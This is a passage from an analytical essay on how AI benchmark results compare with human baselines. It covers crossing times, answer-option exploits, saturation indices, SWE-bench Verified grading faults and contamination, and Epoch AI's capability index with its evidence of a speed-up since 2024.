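| | 69.7% | experts recruited by OpenAI | September 2024 |
| | 81.2% | experts in the original study | after September 2024, by winter 2025 |
| ImageNet (2009) | 81% | five untrained people | 2012 |
| | 88.0% | one person with some practice | 2013 |
| | 94.9% | one person with more practice | February 2015 |
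| Switchboard (1990s) | 5.9% error | Microsoft's transcribers | October 2016 |
| | 5.1% error | IBM's transcribers | not by IBM's 2017 system |

The crowdworkers tested on MMLU knew the answer to only about one question in eight, after correcting for guessing. GPT-3's raw score of 43.9% was already higher than theirs when the benchmark came out.

The 89.8% is an estimate, and nobody took the whole test to produce it. Where they could, Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile score on real exams, which is about 87% for the US medical licensing exam. For subjects without such data, they made what they call an educated guess, then combined the results. The 89.8% is therefore the score of a hypothetical person who does better than 95% of candidates in medicine, law, physics and dozens of other subjects at once.

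OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published on 12 September 2024, reports that GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU, just below the expert estimate, while o1 scored 90.8% and an early version of o1 scored 92.3%. The date when AI passes the human score therefore shifts by up to four years depending on whether the baseline is crowdworkers or experts. With crowdworkers as the baseline, MMLU would not appear on a chart of crossing times.

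GPQA Diamond consists of questions chosen by how the benchmark's own experts and non-experts had answered them. This makes the experts' scores too high and the non-experts' scores too low, in the same way that adversarial filtering distorts a model's starting score. The non-experts scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes a rule that both experts had to answer each question correctly, which would put the experts' score at 100%. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists 81.2%, which suggests that the builders applied the rule less strictly. OpenAI later hired other PhD-level experts, who scored 69.7%. Because these experts had no part in choosing the questions, their score is the better estimate of how experts do on questions they haven't seen before, even though it comes from a company testing its own product.

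GPT-4's early score of 39% was already above the non-experts' score. About ten months after the benchmark's release, OpenAI reported that o1 had scored 77.3%, making it the first model to beat the experts OpenAI had recruited. That was still below the other expert group's score of 81.2%. Models must have passed that score by the winter of 2025, when, according to Burnham, they saturated the benchmark. The choice of expert group could therefore change the date when models overtook experts by as much as 15 months, but the difference is probably much smaller. Scores rose by about two logits a year between GPT-4 and o1, and at that pace the remaining four points would have taken one or two months.

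An overall score can also hide large differences between subjects. o1 got 92.8% of the physics questions right but only 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. Without the experts' scores by subject, we can't tell whether o1 beat the chemists or scored below them and made up the difference in physics.

A model's score also depends on how it is measured. Taking a vote over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond from 50.6% to 56.1%, but o1's only from 77.3% to 78.0%. Some models lose points over formatting because Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer that isn't in the required form, which can put a model below the score expected from guessing.

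**ImageNet.** AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) compares models with two levels of human skill. For the untrained level, AI Impacts tested five people, drawn from its own team and their friends, with no time limit. They scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. For the trained level, it used the 94.9% accuracy that Russakovsky and colleagues had reported for their better annotator. By these measures, models took three years to go from untrained to trained human performance.

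With so few people, the choice of person matters about as much as the training. The 2011 contest winner, with 74.2% accuracy, was already level with the weakest of the five untrained people. No contest winner passed the strongest of them until 2014. All the ImageNet crossing dates in the table depend on seven people, none chosen at random.

Correcting the labelling errors that Volkov and colleagues found in ImageNet would change the human scores as well as the models' scores. To find out how much the human scores would change, someone would have to score people's answers again with the new labels.

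**Switchboard.** The table gives two human error rates, and IBM had earlier estimated a third, about 4%. If systems' error rates had kept falling by 17% to 20% a year, a system at 5.8%, which had just passed Microsoft's transcribers, would have needed another seven or eight months to match IBM's transcribers and about two years to reach 4%. Small differences between the human scores correspond to long delays because systems near the human level took a long time to gain each percentage point.

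On all four tests, the earliest and latest plausible crossing dates are months or years apart. This uncertainty matters most for tests with short crossing times. On ImageNet, three years is a modest share of the 14 years between LeNet, an early image-recognition system from 1998, and AI's crossing of the untrained human level. But on GPQA, a delay of six months would lengthen the crossing time by more than half.

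### Human baselines since 2025

Few researchers have measured people again on old benchmarks, but recent benchmarks show that some builders now try much harder to get the best out of people. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments, hired 24 people who had research experience on their assigned task and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to study the field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before starting. At least two people then attempted each task with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant, and the best attempt became the human score.

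That is a much higher bar than a typical crowdworker's score, and more attempts per task would raise it further. If two experts are equally good, a model as good as either would beat the better of their two attempts only about a third of the time.

Other recent studies still use crowdworkers, with more checks. *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark of workplace decisions in which following a rule may conflict with a goal, had seven crowdworkers with work experience judge each of its 1,200 scenarios, using the same instructions as the models. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) paid 424 workers £15 an hour to answer questions, which took them about three minutes per question on average. They could use the internet and AI tools as long as they didn't rely entirely on AI. A human baseline collected this way partly measures the AI tools, and would rise as those tools improved even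 if people stayed the same.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) handles careless work differently. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, tests how well people or systems learn the rules of a small simulated world by exploring it. The team hired 517 crowdworkers and had 20 of them attempt each problem. Scores varied widely even after attention checks, and the team thought this often reflected differences in effort rather than ability. To represent an average person who was really trying, they used the 80th percentile of the 20 scores on each problem as the human score.

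This correction is reasonable if most low scores came from people who weren't trying, but it sets the baseline too high if they came from people who found the problem hard. On a problem marked only right or wrong, the rule would count people as successful once roughly a fifth of them had solved it. Because a different fifth may succeed on each problem, the combined "human" can score higher than any single participant.

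In a review presented at a machine learning conference in 2025, Wei and colleagues argued that existing human baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support comparisons between people and AI. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, they also proposed a checklist for reporting baselines. The Lab's own collection of human scores illustrates the problem. For the mathematics benchmark MATH, it lists a score of 40% from one computer science PhD student and 90% from one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

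*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, requires a company that reports a human baseline to give at least the time people were allowed and the resources they could use. For full credit, the company must also explain how it motivated them and how long they actually spent on a typical question. OpenAI gave neither the time allowed nor the resources available to the experts whose GPQA scores it reported when it announced o1.

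Declerck and colleagues ask for more, including each person's answers. With these, anyone could recalculate the human score under a different rule or compare the best and worst participants. They could also replace the single date when a model first beat the human score with a range, from the date a model first beat the weakest participant to the date one first beat the strongest.

### Did human baselines get easier to beat?

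If human baselines had always been too low, AI would have reached them sooner, but crossing times would not have fallen over the years. The worked model showed the same for benchmark design in general. Human measurement can explain the fall in crossing times only if baselines became easier to beat over time.

The table shows how benchmark builders arrived at the human score on tests from different years. For ImageNet, the year is when the human score was measured.

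| Test | People behind the human score | How their answers counted |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (2014) | one person who practised on 500 images | individual score |
| SQuAD 1.1 (2016) | crowdworkers, about 24 seconds per question | one worker compared with others |
| GLUE (2019) | crowdworkers with 20 practice items | majority vote of five |
| HellaSwag (2019) | crowdworkers | majority vote of five |
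| MMLU (2020) | exam candidates at the 95th percentile | partly estimated |
| GPQA (2023) | people with or studying for PhDs in the field | average |
| FrontierMath (2025) | 40 top mathematics students and experts, in teams | solved if any team solved it |
| *TasteVal* (2026) | 24 researchers with relevant experience | best attempt |

The change in who was tested between ImageNet and SQuAD fits this explanation. Switchboard's human score also came from professional transcribers, and Declerck and colleagues note that earlier AI systems had faced the world's best players in chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The language benchmarks of the late 2010s used crowdworkers instead. The Dynabench figure covers this period, so part of the contrast between its older and newer benchmarks may come from whom the builders tested.

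ImageNet gives a rough idea of how large that part could be. Williams counts six years for models to reach the human score on ImageNet and one year on GLUE, a difference of five years. If ImageNet's organisers had tested untrained people, models would have reached the human score in 2012, after three years by the same count, and the difference from GLUE would have been two years. If they had used the second annotator, who had practised less, the difference would have been three years.

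That probably overstates the effect. Untrained people do badly on ImageNet because they don't know its 1,000 categories. GLUE's workers were judging ordinary English, had practised a little and voted in groups of five, so their score may have been closer to the best people can do. The earlier estimate for GLUE also suggests a smaller effect, since even a human score of 93.7 would have added only about eight months.

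Since 2020, baselines for the best-known tests have instead become harder to beat. MMLU and GPQA used expert baselines, and models already scored above the non-experts when the tests were published. On FrontierMath, teams of people were given four and a half hours and internet access, and between them they solved 35% of the problems they attempted. This combined figure gives the benchmark a human score, though it is higher than any single team's. Harder baselines take models longer to reach, so they can't explain why models have reached human scores quickly on these newer tests, and if anything they make the speed-up look smaller than it is.

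MMLU and GPQA can also be compared, since both have expert baselines. Scores on MMLU rose by about 0.55 logits a year on the way to the expert level, while scores on GPQA, the newer test, rose almost four times as fast, by about two logits a year between GPT-4 and o1. Some of this difference may be due to MMLU's wider range of difficulty, which slows the rise in its score, but a weaker human baseline can't explain any of it.

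GAIN and AutumnBench show that the move to experts is far from complete. It has mostly affected tests of specialist knowledge, where crowdworkers were no longer a useful comparison. Ordinary people are still the natural choice for tests of everyday reasoning. A chart that combines the two kinds of test therefore gives the same "human level" label to the majority vote of five crowdworkers on HellaSwag and the estimated score of a top exam candidate in 57 subjects on MMLU.

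## Test format and lifespan: what comparisons across many benchmarks find

A model can reach the human score sooner, whoever set it, if the test's format lets the model earn points without the skill the test is named for. Multiple-choice questions, short exact answers and automatic grading keep costs down but make this possible. BERT, for example, often answered SWAG questions correctly without seeing the captions. Researchers have since tested much stronger models in the same way, and others have compared dozens of benchmarks to see which kinds stop being useful.

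### Answering without the question

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They trained it on a benchmark's training items, or on half of the test items if the benchmark had no training items, and tested it on items not used in training. Because the model was never shown the questions, any score above chance came from differences between the right and wrong options.

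MMLU-Pro raises MMLU's four answer options to ten, and SuperGPQA expands on GPQA with the help of language models. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. The last column of the table, calculated from the scores, shows the share of answers a model would have to know to get the same score if it guessed the rest.

| Test | Score from guessing | Score from the options alone | Equivalent share known |
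|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |

On HellaSwag, the trained model came within nine points of the human score without reading the scene it was supposed to continue. GoldenSwag, a corrected selection of HellaSwag items, was meant to fix this, but the trained model scored 93% on it. Adding wrong options to MMLU-Pro didn't help either. GPT-4 Turbo wrote them, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options are easier to tell from the right answer.

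These scores show how much the options reveal about the correct answer, which may be more than an ordinary model uses. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models, including GPT-5, the answer options without the questions and with no extra training. They used 1,000 questions each from MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC (a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI). Every model scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

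The team then read 180 of the models' written explanations for ARC answers and found that some models relied on superficial cues. One question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given only the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle", without the question. It correctly chose the engine because the engine was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the team replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got the question wrong.

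More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones or worked out the missing question. When models guessed the question, their guess matched the real one in 83% of cases where they answered correctly and 9% where they answered incorrectly. Working out a missing question takes knowledge of the subject, so a high score without the question doesn't prove that a test is worthless. The models' explanations may not reflect how they reached their answers, although the explanations passed three standard checks.

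### Taking the options away

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) ran a more direct experiment in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, asking 27 models the same questions from 15 benchmarks with and without answer options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had to write the answer themselves.

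Guessing explains part of this gap. Without options, OpenAI's o3 answered 77.3% of questions correctly, and guessing the rest from four options should raise that to about 83%. But nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options. Working out an answer and then picking the closest option accounted for only about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without them.

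In another version, Raman and colleagues replaced one option in every question with "No other option is correct". This was the right answer to a quarter of the four-option questions. One DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters chose it in only 58% of those cases, and chose a wrong answer in the rest.

The gap of 30 to 40 points may overstate how much the answer options raise scores. A program graded the written answers by checking for a matching number, formula or phrase, so it could reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Chandak and colleagues avoided this by having a language model compare each written answer with the official one. Its judgements agreed with those of human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. On GPQA Diamond, scores still fell by more than 20% without the options, and the best model they tested scored 60%. They used only 126 of the 198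 questions, since many of the others made no sense without the options or had several right answers.

A drop of this size affects crossing times less than it seems to. Models improved by about two logits a year between GPT-4 and o1, and at that pace a fall from 80% to 60% would set them back by about six months. The delay in reaching the human score would probably be shorter, because the experts also had options to choose from and would do worse without them. The studies compare models only with one another, so they don't show how much worse the experts would do.

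Harder options may not fix the problem. Raman and colleagues found that most models gained less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's, whereas Chandak and colleagues' classifier gained more, probably because it was trained on MMLU-Pro items and could learn what their wrong answers look like. A model whose training data included many such items might do the same. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) also found that some of the extra options were implausible and that some questions now had more than one right answer.

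Multiple choice can therefore help models reach the human level sooner on a given test. But it would make crossing times fall over the years only if formats became narrower or models got better at using the options. Both may have happened for a while. Switchboard required systems to write out whole conversations, while HellaSwag and MMLU offered four options, and Raman and colleagues found that reasoning models generally gained more from the options than other models. However, the steepest recent rises were on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2, which offer no options.

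### Sixty benchmarks compared

If narrow formats shorten a benchmark's useful life, the pattern should appear across many benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues looked for it in 60 text-only language benchmarks. They started with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that AI developers published between 2022 and late 2025, dropped those used in fewer than five reports, and added others to fill gaps. A group of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format, origin and top five scores.

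The team measured saturation, the loss of a test's power to separate the best models, with an index between 0 and 1:

index = exp(−R²)

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

When the top five models have almost the same score, R is close to 0 and the index is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. An index of 0.7 means the scores of the best and fifth-best models are about 0.6 standard errors apart.

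The standard error of a score s on n items is usually √(s(1 − s)/n). Akhtar and colleagues replaced n with its square root so that a few enormous tests wouldn't dominate the results. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%. Replacing 500 with its square root, about 22, gives a standard error of 3.4 points and an index of 0.92, which counts as "very high" saturation. The usual formula would give a standard error of 0.7 points and an index of 0.14, which counts as "low" saturation.

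The team tested how much such choices affected the results for all 60 benchmarks. When it used the usual standard error, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% kept the same saturation level. When it used the top three models instead of the top five, 48% kept the same level. The study's headline finding, that 29 of the 60 benchmarks have high or very high saturation, is therefore less reliable than its ranking of the benchmarks.

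The index also doesn't account for whether scores are near the maximum, although the team's definition of saturation requires them to be. LiveBench, a test whose builders regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 even though the best models score only about 79%. The team attributes this to stagnation, which a better model could end. The 29 benchmarks therefore include at least one that models haven't come close to mastering.

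The table shows five of the comparisons between types of benchmark.

| Groups compared | Number of benchmarks | Difference in saturation | Difference in average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed and open answers | 28 and 31 | none clear | not significant |
| public and private test items | 56 and 4 | none clear | similar |
| English only and multilingual | 44 and 16 | English higher | English 16 months older |
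| fixed templates and varied wording | 14 and 46 | not significant | similar |
| known faults and none reported | 40 and 20 | faulty higher | faulty 21 months older |

The first row comes closest to testing whether benchmarks with narrow formats saturate sooner, but it is a weak test. The groups are so small that their shares of saturated benchmarks would have to differ by about 25 percentage points to stand out from chance. The "open" group also includes MATH-500, where the answer is usually a short number or formula. The row therefore compares benchmarks that offer answer options with those that don't, and it provides little evidence on whether benchmarks with short, automatically graded answers saturate sooner than those with long answers that people judge.

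It is also compatible with the experiments on answer options. If options raise all five leading models' scores by a similar amount, the models will reach the human score earlier, but the gap between first and fifth place will hardly change.

Akhtar and colleagues advise builders not to rely on keeping test items private, but they had only four private benchmarks, so they could hardly have detected a benefit from privacy. If private tests saturated as often as the rest, there would still be about a 7% chance that none of the four would be saturated.

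Age had a small effect. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a statistical model that included all the properties, age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors, and larger tests were less saturated. But the index depends partly on the number of items, because a larger test has a smaller standard error, so some of that effect comes from how the index is calculated.

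Tests written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of a similar age, which is the best evidence in the study that design matters. But crowdsourced tests were older on average, and the researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of a test's age from the effect of who wrote it. The study gives ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as examples of tests that have resisted saturation, but by July 2026 the best models had scored above 90% on both BIG-Bench Hard and ARC-AGI-1.

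### What a single snapshot leaves out

Akhtar and colleagues' results don't show when models reached human scores, since a benchmark can saturate before or after that point. The team left out human scores because they are often missing or inconsistent.

The study also can't test whether builders made newer benchmarks easier to pass, because it has no measure of how hard they meant each test to be. The team recorded the best score in each benchmark's original paper, but did not use it as a predictor or compare it with a human score. Two tests of the same age and format could differ in saturation simply because models started at 70% on one and 3% on the other.

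Finally, the scores come from a single point in time, so a test that saturated in its first year looks the same as one that took seven years. To measure a change in speed, researchers would need the date when each test saturated.

The small effect of age is still surprising. Suppose 43% of tests are saturated after one year, roughly the average age one might expect for tests under two years old, and the same share of the remaining tests saturates each year after that. More than 95% should then be saturated after six years, but the study found only 54.5% in the oldest group. Newer tests may be saturating faster than older ones did. Many saturated older tests may also be missing from the sample because developers had stopped reporting them and nobody updated their rankings. The data can't separate these explanations.

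### Growth curves up to 2022

An earlier study followed scores over time on a much larger set of benchmarks. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from the website Papers With Code. Only about half had results from three or more dates. For benchmarks with at least five record scores over at least a year, the team grouped the curves by shape:

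| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| early growth, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| little change, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

A quick rise to a plateau was therefore common before today's models, but not the usual pattern. The plateaus are also hard to interpret because, as Ott and colleagues note, scores can stop rising when they reach the maximum, when methods stop improving or when researchers lose interest. They compared each gain with the difference between a benchmark's first and last recorded results, so a curve could level off far below the human score.

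Their data also show that researchers spread their effort unevenly. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. Charts of famous benchmarks therefore show progress where researchers were trying hardest. On language tasks, Ott and colleagues saw a slight cluster of large gains in 2018 and 2019, the years when models passed the human score on GLUE. That fits a real speed-up in language models, but it could also reflect the many new benchmarks that appeared in those years and still had room for large gains.

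### SWE-bench Verified: faulty grading and exposed answers

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix. A program then runs tests the model can't see, and the model gets credit only if its code passes all of them. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of the problems, with three people reviewing each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

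The best score later rose from 74.9% to only 80.9% in six months. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company investigated whether the models or the test caused the slowdown. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct repair doesn't need. One test looked for a function named "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions.
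- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single fault, while the tests also covered two others.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The engineers checked only problems that a strong model had struggled with, which are more likely to be faulty, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59.4%. But 59.4% of the 138 problems they checked is 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If correct repairs fail on all 82, a perfect programmer would score at most about 84%, three points above the best score at the time. Automatic grading made this test last longer by marking some of the models' correct repairs as wrong.

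Exposure to the test in training has the opposite effect. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers often train models on public code. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem description did not specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

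OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per problem. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some problems. GPT-5 had the official solution and could have revealed parts of it in its prompts, but a second model checked the strongest cases for such leaks.

The 31 suspicious problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had gained in six months, but the audit doesn't estimate how many points exposure added. This comparison is rough because earlier models may have solved some of the same problems. A score well above 84% would be a stronger warning sign, since it would suggest a model was passing tests that a correct repair should fail.

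The two problems also distort the curve at different points. Models trained before a test appeared can't have seen it, while later ones may have, so exposure makes scores rise faster after publication. Faulty grading matters most near the top, where few sound problems remain unsolved, and can make progress seem to stop. Changes in the testing software also distort the curve. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" and notes that Epoch made a major upgrade in February 2026 to the software it uses to run the test. A jump in Epoch's scores around that date could come from the upgrade.

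Exposure also occurs outside programming tests. The BenchMarker team searched the web for questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online. The true share may be higher, because the search tool missed many questions that people could find by hand. Across the benchmarks, models tended to score higher on questions that were online. Some of those questions may be easier, so the difference in scores doesn't measure how much the models had memorised.

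## Putting all benchmarks on one scale

In the worked model, scores on a single benchmark couldn't separate better AI from more uniform items, but overlapping scores from many benchmarks can. Researchers can use them to estimate each model's ability together with each benchmark's difficulty and slope (a in the worked model). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using a method similar to item response models, which estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Epoch AI, where three of the five authors work, compares the result to chess, where players and puzzles are rated on the same scale.

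### Fitting ability, difficulty and slope together

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. They left out models with three or fewer scores, which do little to link one benchmark to another. The fit works as follows:

1. Set every ability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1.
2. Use the logistic curve to predict each of the 1,324 scores.
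3. Adjust the numbers to reduce the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the sum stops falling.

The scores don't determine where zero falls on the scale or how large a unit is. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fix WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI regularly updates using the same method, rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 points and GPT-5 gets 150.

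### Three models and two benchmarks

Suppose three models came out a year apart and took two tests, called Easy and Hard. Nobody ran the third model on Easy.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (2023) | 50% | 12% |
| Model 2 (2024) | 73% | 50% |
| Model 3 (2025) | – | 88% |

We fix Easy's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. Model 1 scores 50% on it, so its ability is 0. Model 2 scores 73%, which is one logit higher, so its ability is 1.

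Both models also took Hard, where the same one-unit difference in ability raised the score by two logits, from 12% to 50%, so Hard's slope is 2. Its difficulty is 1, because Model 2 has an ability of 1 and gets half the items right. Model 3 scored 88% on Hard, which is two logits above 50%. With a slope of 2, that is one unit above Hard's difficulty, so Model 3's ability is 2.

In the fit, ability rose by one unit each year, and models gained one logit a year on Easy and two on Hard because Hard's curve is steeper. A chart of the raw scores would make this difference look like an acceleration.

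This depends on enough overlap between the models tested on each benchmark. If Model 1 had not taken Hard, the remaining scores would fit equally well with a slope of 1 and an ability of 3 for Model 3, and progress would seem to have doubled in 2025. Real benchmarks have many more scores, but the newest ones have few from models that do well. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these tests, because most of the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve.

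### What the fit removes and what it leaves

The fit removes the effects of a high starting score and a steep slope, the two parts of benchmark design that shortened crossing times most in the worked model. It uses no human scores, so weak human baselines do not affect it. It also does not use release dates, so it does not force ability to rise steadily over time.

Putting all benchmarks on one scale removes only part of the effect of test format. If answer options raise every model's score on a test by the same number of logits, the fit assigns the test a lower difficulty. But in the experiments by Raman and colleagues, reasoning models generally gained more from the options than other models did. That extra gain would raise the reasoning models' estimated ability.

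Tuning to popular tests could inflate ability in the same way. To check, Ho and colleagues split benchmarks from 2024 onwards into those that at least one leading AI company had reported and those that none had. Models' estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to two or three months of progress at the average rate. Random splits often produced differences of this size, so the result was not statistically significant. This doesn't rule out tuning, since companies can prepare for tests they never report, or for whole types of task.

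The largest remaining problem is the choice of skills. Suppose Hard is a mathematics test, and models always improve twice as fast in mathematics as in other skills. The fit still gives Hard a slope of 2, and the trend stays straight. But if the pace of progress in mathematics doubles in 2025 and other skills keep their old pace, Model 3 scores 98% on Hard and gets an ability of 3. Without a score for Model 3 on Easy, the data can't show that only mathematics sped up.

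A single number predicts most scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models. Clear exceptions included several of Anthropic's Claude models, which did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, where models identify places from images.

### The speed-up in 2024

From 2023 onwards, the ability of the frontier model rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. When Ho and colleagues randomly dropped some benchmarks and repeated the fit 100 times, the median rate was almost the same. But when the trend was fitted as a line with one bend, the rate appeared to change in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69.

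Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* repeats the analysis with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch kept only the 17 that set a new record on the index, then fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The fit with the smallest squared errors put the bend at 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 afterwards, an increase of 85% that Epoch rounds up to 90% in its summary.

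Epoch estimated the uncertainty by randomly resampling the data and refitting the lines. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The bent line beat a single straight line in 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra bend. One comparison, AIC, favoured the bent line by 13.5 to 1 on the original data, but the usual correction for small samples would reduce that to 4 to 1 or less. The evidence for a speed-up is fairly good, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

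The two results are also nearly the same result. Ho and colleagues' rates convert to about 8 and 16 index points a year, and both analyses apply the same method to Epoch's collection of scores. Their agreement shows that the finding holds when the data change slightly, but it isn't independent confirmation.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve, not only a bent line. It fitted each one to the earlier data, measured how well it predicted scores over the following six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the test. It did this for four measures: the index, a combined mathematics scale, WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks) and the time horizons of METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

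On every measure except WeirdML, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data don't show whether progress jumped to a new steady rate or kept speeding up.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test for acceleration could easily have missed it. Epoch notes that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies can train models more easily because a computer can check the answers. This matches the example where only mathematics sped up, and it is a good reason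 not to read the index as a measure of general AI progress.

In an update using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The trend for reasoning models was close to a straight line, so the pace changed once and then stayed roughly steady.

The figure of 6 depends on where the older line starts. Epoch began it with GPT-4 in March 2023, and the record then rose by only 0.3 points in almost a year. The earlier analysis included models from before GPT-4 and found a rise of 8.3 points a year. Models without reasoning training also sped up after that slow year, gaining 11 points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 a year later, which reasoning models can't explain. However, GPT-4's score is uncertain by four or five points either way.

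In the worked model, an 85% faster rise in ability would cut a crossing time from two years to a little over one. That accounts for a substantial part of the recent shortening, but not for the sevenfold difference in pace between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

The index also doesn't cover the contrast that made the Dynabench figure famous, because its data begin in December 2021, after models had already passed the human scores on MNIST, ImageNet and GLUE.

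### How soon would a speed-up show?

Ho and colleagues also tested whether their method would detect a doubling in the pace of progress. They simulated ten years of model releases in which ability rose steadily until 2027 and then twice as fast, while benchmark difficulty kept rising at the original pace. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the team discarded scores close to 0% or 100%. They then fitted the remaining scores and looked for a bend in the frontier.

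With moderate random noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. Raising the noise from half that level to four times that level roughly quadrupled the detection time.

In simulations where progress never sped up, the method still falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it for flagging possible speed-ups that need further investigation. On the real data, the method found a 1.95-fold speed-up, just below the threshold of 2 they had set for reporting one.

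The simulations test how well the method works on noisy data when its assumptions hold. They don't include cases where one skill accelerates and the others don't, or where benchmark builders respond to faster progress with different kinds of tests.

### Placing people on the scale

An ability of 2.54 has no obvious meaning, so the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to make it interpretable by adding groups of people to the data as if they were models. It estimated each group's ability from the published human scores it had collected.

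| Group | Estimated ability | When models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | late 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| Experts in the field | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committees of experts | 2.97 | not yet, in the Lab's data |
| Top performers | 4.53 | October 2027, if the trend continues |

GPT-5 was the strongest model in these data, at 2.81. The best models on Epoch's index have since gained about 12 points, or half a unit on this scale, so they have probably passed the committees too. The conversion is rough because adding people and removing tests changed the scale slightly.

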